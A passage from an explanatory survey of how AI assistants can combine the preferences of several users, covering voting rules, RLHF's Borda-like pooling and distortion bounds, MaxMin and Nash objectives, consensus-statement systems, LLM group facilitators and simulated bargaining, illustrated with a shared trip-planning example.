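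| Version | Sum | Veto, then sum | Product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gains | P | Q | R | S |
| C finds a cheap train, so every plan gains C 25 points less | P | R | S | S |
| C's usual route closes, so every plan gains C 20 points more | P | P | Q | R |

Each rule produces a different sequence of choices. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would add a fifth sequence (R, S, R). No plan has equal gains in the second or third version, so a preference for matching numbers can't explain those choices.

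The prompt should say that the three users have equal authority and that a point means the same for each of them. Some versions should also avoid words such as "fair", since the wording strongly affected earlier models. Because the models in Du's study often changed their answers, researchers would have to run each version many times, changing the order of the plans and the names of the users. They could then repeat the test, replacing the table with messages in which A, B and C describe their wishes. If a model chose R with the table but P from the messages, it probably misjudged the gains rather than changing its rule.

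The rest of the test needs real users. Researchers could form groups of three, assign the positions at random and pay each person according to the plan. Everyone can check gains in money, though an extra dollar may matter more to one person than to another. Another version could use time instead, with a better plan letting someone leave a tedious task earlier.

Before learning their positions, participants would say which plan the assistant should choose. After learning them, they would rate its choice and decide whether to accept it or take the fallback. Participants who refuse should actually get the fallback, because people may call a plan acceptable more readily when their answer changes nothing. Outsiders would rate the same choices, which would show whether ratings like those in the restaurant study are a good substitute for the views of the people affected.

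*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) also identifies a need for broader tests of how voting rules work with language-model agents. It cites an earlier comparison that covered only one voting rule, which tended to raise overall utility, while a model acting as mediator could favour marginalised groups.

Some groups should also make several decisions in a row, with a different person in C's position each time in half of these groups and the same person every time in the rest. If the assistant maximises the sum, the person who keeps losing may start to refuse plans. The ratings and refusals would show how many losses people accept before they stop trusting the assistant.

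## Building assistants that look for agreement

Developers train assistants partly on people's choices between two answers to the same request. This training combines many people's preferences, usually by a rule that nobody deliberately chose. Researchers have tried replacing that rule, and some have built systems that look for something every member of a particular group could accept.

### One reward for many raters

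The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), the reward model predicts that a rater will choose x with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. All the raters share one reward model, so each answer gets a single score however much people disagree about it.

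*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that when the assistant includes this information, 60% of users lose 1 point each and the other 40% gain 10. The average gain is then 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points. But if every rater picks the answer they prefer, the answer without the information wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the assistant learns to leave the grant out. The data would be the same if the minority gained 1,000 points each instead of 10.

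The result can change if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose a preference of 1 point leads someone to pick their favourite 73% of the time. The majority's answer then wins 44% of the comparisons, so the assistant learns to mention the grant. How consistently people choose therefore partly reflects how strongly they feel. But once the majority's preference exceeds about 1.6 points, its answer wins more than half the comparisons no matter how much the minority has at stake.

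Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two answers and raters compare randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks the answers by *Borda count*, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count depends on how often raters prefer it to another answer picked at random. If each rater ranks all the options, an option gets one point from each rater for every option ranked below it. Among the four trip plans, P gets 6 points from the three colleagues, Q gets 5, R gets 4 and S gets 3. If separate travel is added as an option, P and Q tie at 8, because C ranks P below travelling alone.

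Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe the usual result of pooling as a "majoritarian compromise". That fits the grant example, but a Borda count can also go against a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers x, y, z and 40% rank them y, z, x. Per 100 raters, y gets 140 points and x gets 120, so y wins although 60% prefer x. If the developer leaves out z, x wins. The winner therefore depends on which answers raters compare. *Aggregation* points out that developers may show raters too many answers of one kind, such as long or controversial ones.

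### How far the average can fall

Pooled training doesn't guarantee the highest average utility either, so it may fail even a utilitarian who would accept a bad result for a minority to get that average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the shortfall by the *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average. If the best possible average is 0.6 and the model achieves 0.2, the distortion is 3.

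Utilities in the analysis run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β describes how reliably people's choices follow them. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but someone who values the two answers only 0.1 apart picks the better one 62% of the time.

Suppose that 20% of users value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But every answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so we can't identify the best one from pooled comparisons. If each user supplies only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2, or about 2.5 in this case.

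RLHF has a worse guarantee. Its distortion can be at least about β when β is large, even if the assistant is free to move to any answer. If the assistant has to stay close to the original model, as it does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compared other answers with a popular one that the original model almost never gives. The scores then reflect how the other answers did against the popular one, and are a poor guide to how they compare with each other.

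Gölz and colleagues found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. The method, which is unrelated to the Nash product, looks for a mix of answers that raters would choose at least half the time over any rival mix. But when raters split 60–40 between two answers, it still favours the majority's answer, so a good guarantee about the average doesn't protect a minority.

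These results are about worst cases and don't measure how far any current assistant falls short. They do undermine the idea that pooled training simply implements utilitarianism, so someone who wants to maximize total welfare also has a reason to object to it.

### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the shared reward model with one for each group of like-minded raters. The assistant's training objective becomes

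(lowest average reward of any group) − λ × (distance from the original model),

where λ sets the penalty for straying. The method doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to which group:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each rater to the one that best explains their choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' choices, then reassign the raters. Repeat until the groups settle.
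3. Find the group whose reward model gives the assistant's current answers the lowest average score.
4. Train the assistant briefly to raise that score, then return to step 3.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, a small model, with three pairs of groups. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original's. In the last column, the first group supplied ten times as many raters as the second.

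| Pair | Maximin | Pooled, equal numbers | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Under maximin, the larger group did only about 1 percentage point worse than under the pooled mixture that suited it best, a difference too small to mean much in a test with 50 prompts. The smaller group did 10 to 15 points better than under the 10-to-1 mixture.

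The loss was probably small because one answer could often please both groups. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted a positive tone and 20% wanted brevity, and a review can easily be both. Compromise is harder in the trip example, where choosing S instead of Q takes a total of 60 points from A and B and gives C 25. Maximin also protects a group regardless of its size, so a few raters with unusual tastes could change how the assistant answers everyone.

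### Nash and leximin objectives

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao et al., 2024) assumes that the developer knows which party each rater belongs to. Its method estimates a separate reward for each party, using patterns common to all of them so that each party needs to supply less data. It then looks for the assistant that maximises the average of the parties' expected rewards (utilitarian), their product (Nash) or the smallest of them (maximin).

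The estimates may be wrong, so the method scores each candidate assistant using the least favourable rewards that still fit the data. This prevents an assistant from scoring well just because the developer knows little about what one party wants.

In their example, one party values answers x, y and z at 1, 0.5 and 0, and an equally large party values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. When their preferences are pooled, every comparison splits 50–50, so the reward model can't identify y as the compromise. The utilitarian objective can't either, because all three answers average 0.5. The Nash and maximin objectives both select y. Each party then gets half a point less than it would from its favourite, but avoids the risk of getting nothing.

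Leximin works like maximin but breaks ties in favour of the next worst-off party. If a fourth answer were worth 0.5 to one party and 0.7 to the other, maximin would rank it level with y, while leximin would prefer it, and neither party would be worse off than under y. In other cases a majority can lose as much under leximin as under maximin, because leximin never accepts a loss to the worst-off party in exchange for gains to others.

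Comparisons show differences in value but not where zero is, and the Nash product depends on the zero point. Zhong and colleagues set it by adding a constant to every reward, and they acknowledge that the choice of constant can change which assistant is best. In bargaining terms, the developer has to decide what each party's fallback is worth.

The unit of reward is also questionable. A party that picks one answer over another 90% of the time gets a reward difference of 2.2, while one that picks it 75% of the time gets 1.1. The first party may care twice as much, or its members may read more carefully. The unit doesn't matter for the Nash product if the zero point is right, but it affects the average and the minimum.

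Counting parties instead of people also puts the majority at a disadvantage. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight, so if one party has 90 people and another has 10, each member of the smaller party has nine times as much influence on the average as each member of the larger one.

*MPO* (2025) describes maximin training as unstable and computationally demanding, since it needs several reward models and has to balance competing goals. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It tested training on the lowest, average or highest group reward, and a method that adapts the weights during training. The adaptive method gave the worst-off group a higher score than averaging did, and its lowest group scores were about 0.89 to 0.94 out of 1. Training on the highest reward could raise the average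 while the worst-off group's score collapsed. But the models were predicting how likely each group was to prefer different answers, which is easier to do well for every group at once than choosing one plan for them all.

*APPA* (2026), which also adapts the weights, averages each group's score over all the test questions before taking the minimum. Even when that minimum is high, a group could still get a terrible answer to the question that matters most to it.

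Shapira and colleagues suggest preserving the disagreement by training a set of reward models so that the share of models scoring one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the grant example, 60% of the models would give the higher score to the version that leaves the information out. An assistant could then show both versions or choose between them at random. Three people sharing a trip can't use both plans, however, so the assistant would have to choose at random, and C might veto that.

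### Writing a statement together

All of these methods fix how people are weighted before the assistant interacts with them. Consensus-writing systems instead work with the actual members of a group. In 2022 Michiel Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned language models to find consensus among people with different preferences. Zhong and colleagues note that this work combined the preferences using the family of rules that runs from the sum to maximin.

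The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024. Each participant first writes an opinion on a question, and then the system works in rounds:

1. A language model writes several candidate statements for the whole group.
2. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
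4. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the language model uses their criticisms to write new candidates.

The second step relies on simulated votes, but people can correct them in the fourth. If the system wrongly assumed that C doesn't mind an early departure, C can point out the mistake before the group decides.

Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this applies fairness too late. The voting rule can only choose among statements the language model has already written. If none of them mentions C's concern, no voting rule can add it.

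They therefore apply a maximin rule while the statement is being written. Each participant has a stand-in, a language model given that person's opinion. The stand-in assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the product of the probabilities of the words in a statement measures how well the whole statement fits that person. The search keeps four unfinished statements at a time, extends each of them, and then keeps the four whose lowest score among the participants is highest.

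In one illustration, one person favours solar power and another favours nuclear. A statement calling for clean energy "with a diverse portfolio" scores 0.56 for the first person and 0.63 for the second. One that prioritises solar scores 0.49 and 0.14, and one that favours nuclear scores 0.20 and 0.60. The maximin rule picks the diverse portfolio statement.

Blair and Larson compared methods on three topics from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured how unexpected a statement's wording was to the stand-in it suited least, so lower scores are better. Their search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary attempts, 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine built on the same small model, and 15.69 for the original system's statements.

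This comparison favours the new statements because the search optimises the same quantity that the test measures, using the same model, while a different model wrote the original statements. More importantly, no participant rated the new statements. In a separate check with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the stand-ins' scores correlated only weakly with people's own ratings, though the correlation rose as the model saw more of each person's opinion. The result is good evidence that the search finds statements the stand-ins accept, but much weaker evidence that people would accept them.

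Blair and Larson also describe a lottery over statements that maximises the Nash product, which is the product of people's expected scores. Each subgroup has a proportional share of the probability, so one person out of three has a third. Under this lottery, no subgroup could use its share separately to make one of its members better off without making another worse off. Choosing the statement with the highest total score did not guarantee this, and in their simulations subgroups could gain more by using their shares separately as opinions became more polarised.

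Whatever the method, people can often agree on words without agreeing on what to do. A, B and C would probably all endorse "We should travel together at a time that suits everyone", but they would still have to choose among Q, R and S. Blair and Larson had to search several words ahead, partly because searching only one word ahead tends to produce hedged statements. They recommend treating the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

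### Helping a group decide

An assistant can also join the conversation and leave the decision to the group. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of this approach at Google DeepMind, with 879 participants. Groups of three helped to divide $7,200 among charities. In each of three rounds, every participant privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it with the others for five minutes, and then privately split it again. The researchers measured how much closer the participants' answers were after the discussion than before it.

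The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one that asked questions and stepped in when the group agreed too quickly, and no facilitator. Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement, though most people preferred having one.

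The median group scored 100 out of 100 for agreement after the discussion, which left little room for improvement. The researchers had told participants that closer agreement would give their group more influence over the real donations. Participants also had no personal stake comparable to C's, since being persuaded to give more to an animal charity didn't mean taking a worse trip.

The task in the charity studies also differs from writing a statement. The Habermas Machine drafts the text that participants judge, and it can look for wording that covers several views. In the charity studies, the facilitator only talked, while the participants decided how to divide the money. General wording can't cover a disagreement over amounts, so success at one task doesn't imply success at the other.

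The facilitators did change some decisions. Compared with having no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. According to Parisi and colleagues, facilitators often repeated a participant's unusual proposal, which made it more prominent and perhaps more respectable. If A opened the trip discussion by suggesting P, an assistant that kept summarising "the proposal so far" could inadvertently help A.

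People who preferred a facilitator often said that it made the discussion more inclusive. But with a facilitator, participants wrote slightly fewer messages, the messages were spread no more evenly among them, and they rated feeling heard at 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 without one. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has given everyone a say.

### Imagined agreement

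Asking everyone affected takes time, and some people may be impossible to reach. Levine and colleagues propose *resource-rational contractualism* as a way to decide how much effort an AI should spend on finding an agreement. The ideal is actual bargaining among everyone affected, but an AI can approximate it by simulating the bargain, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, adding up welfare with weights that people have already agreed on, or following an established rule. Methods that take less effort suit familiar situations with low stakes, and those that take more suit unusual or important ones.

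They express this as a choice among methods *m*. The AI should pick the one with the highest expected value of

Δu₁(x_m) × Δu₂(x_m) × … × Δu_N(x_m) − C(m),

where x_m is the option that the method leads to, Δuᵢ is person *i*'s gain from it, and C(m) is the cost of using the method. Suppose a simple rule leads the travel assistant to Q and a simulated bargain leads it to R. The simulation raises the product from 42,000 to 67,500, so it is worthwhile if it costs at most 25,500 more than the rule.

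A cost of 25,500 is hard to interpret here. If we measure C's gains in units a quarter of the size, the improvement becomes 102,000 while the cost stays the same, so the assistant may abandon the rule even though only the units have changed. Subtracting a cost from the product removes its main advantage, which is that units don't matter. Using the logarithm of the product would fix this, because rescaling C's gains would then add the same amount to every method's score.

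Levine and colleagues treat the welfare sum as a substitute for bargaining that takes less effort, and suggest weighting everyone equally by default. That works when the option with the highest sum is one people would have agreed to. For the trip, that option is P, which C would refuse, so the approximation fails in the kind of conflict that makes an agreement valuable.

Levine and colleagues tested the approach by giving models 240 cases that AI agents might face, such as deciding whether to open a protected file when the collaborator it belongs to can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules used few words but did badly on these cases, while those told to simulate a bargain were right almost every time but wrote the most. Letting the models choose the method gave results in between,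 with the clearest improvement in the smallest model, o4-mini.

However, the researchers defined the right answers as those that an ideal bargain would produce, so it is unsurprising that simulating a bargain did well. The difficult cases also have a solution that benefits everyone, so the test doesn't show how well a model would choose among Q, R and S, where every alternative makes somebody worse off.

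A deeper objection is that a simulated person hasn't consented to anything. C's acceptance of a plan is evidence that the plan is good enough for C, and it also gives the others permission to go ahead. A simulation can supply some of the evidence but not the permission. If C had good personal reasons for refusing that the assistant didn't know about, "you would have agreed" would be a poor answer to C's complaint.

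Defenders can reply that we often act on what someone would want. If a neighbour's house is flooding, you may break a window to turn off the water without asking. But this example is persuasive because the neighbour is hard to reach, waiting would make the damage worse, and almost anyone would agree. Colleagues on the same chat channel can usually answer within a day, and their interests conflict.

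The chance of a wrong prediction also grows with the number of users. Suppose an assistant proposes a plan that it expects all three colleagues to accept, with a 90% chance of being right about each. If its errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that all three would accept. With ten users, the chance is 35%. Simulation is a good way to decide what to propose, but relying on it instead of asking people is risky. It is easier to justify when the decision is small and easy to reverse, and the users have agreed in advance to let the assistant act this way.

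### Equal approval on contested topics

When a request calls for an explanation instead of a plan, a shared assistant can include several views in one answer, as when users with opposing politics ask about immigration. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard for such answers called *maximum equal approval*. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side.

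Developers could test this with a survey. Suppose three possible answers get these approval rates:

| Answer | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% |
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% |

Answer 1 might win an ordinary vote if the first side were larger, but maximum equal approval gives each side the same weight whatever its size. The definition is unclear about whether answer 2 or answer 3 should win. If the percentages must be equal, answer 2 wins, although answer 3 has more support on both sides. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which sounds like maximin and would favour answer 3. The maximin reading is more sensible, because requiring equality would reject an answer that both sides like better.

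An answer meets the standard if people think it represents them fairly, which is much easier to achieve than agreement with its conclusion. The standard also allows an assistant to change people's minds. Stray argues that training an assistant never to do so would be a mistake, because it might then hide good arguments or even lie. The standard still requires somebody to decide what the sides are, and people may call an answer unfair because it includes an accurate fact they dislike.

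Fair representation can't settle which trip to book, since C might agree that the assistant described everyone's wishes perfectly and still object to P. But before proposing a plan, the assistant could summarise what each colleague wants and why, and ask all three whether the summary is fair. That would catch some of its mistakes before they affected the choice.

### Writing the rule down

The orders of priority that Anthropic and OpenAI have published don't determine which plan an assistant should choose for users of equal rank. But Anthropic's order generally puts operators above users, so if an employer, as the operator, told the assistant to maximise the total, that instruction would normally take priority over the three colleagues' agreement to prefer R.

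An employer who wants the assistant to look for agreement should also specify who can block a plan, what happens if the users can't agree, and which rule picks among the plans that everyone accepts. The employer should also specify when the assistant may act on a prediction of their answers and when it has to ask. For the trip, the assistant might send R to each of the three colleagues privately, so that the first reply doesn't influence the others, and book it only if everyone says yes. If C says no, the assistant could ask why before trying another plan, since C may object to something that is easy to change, such as the departure time.
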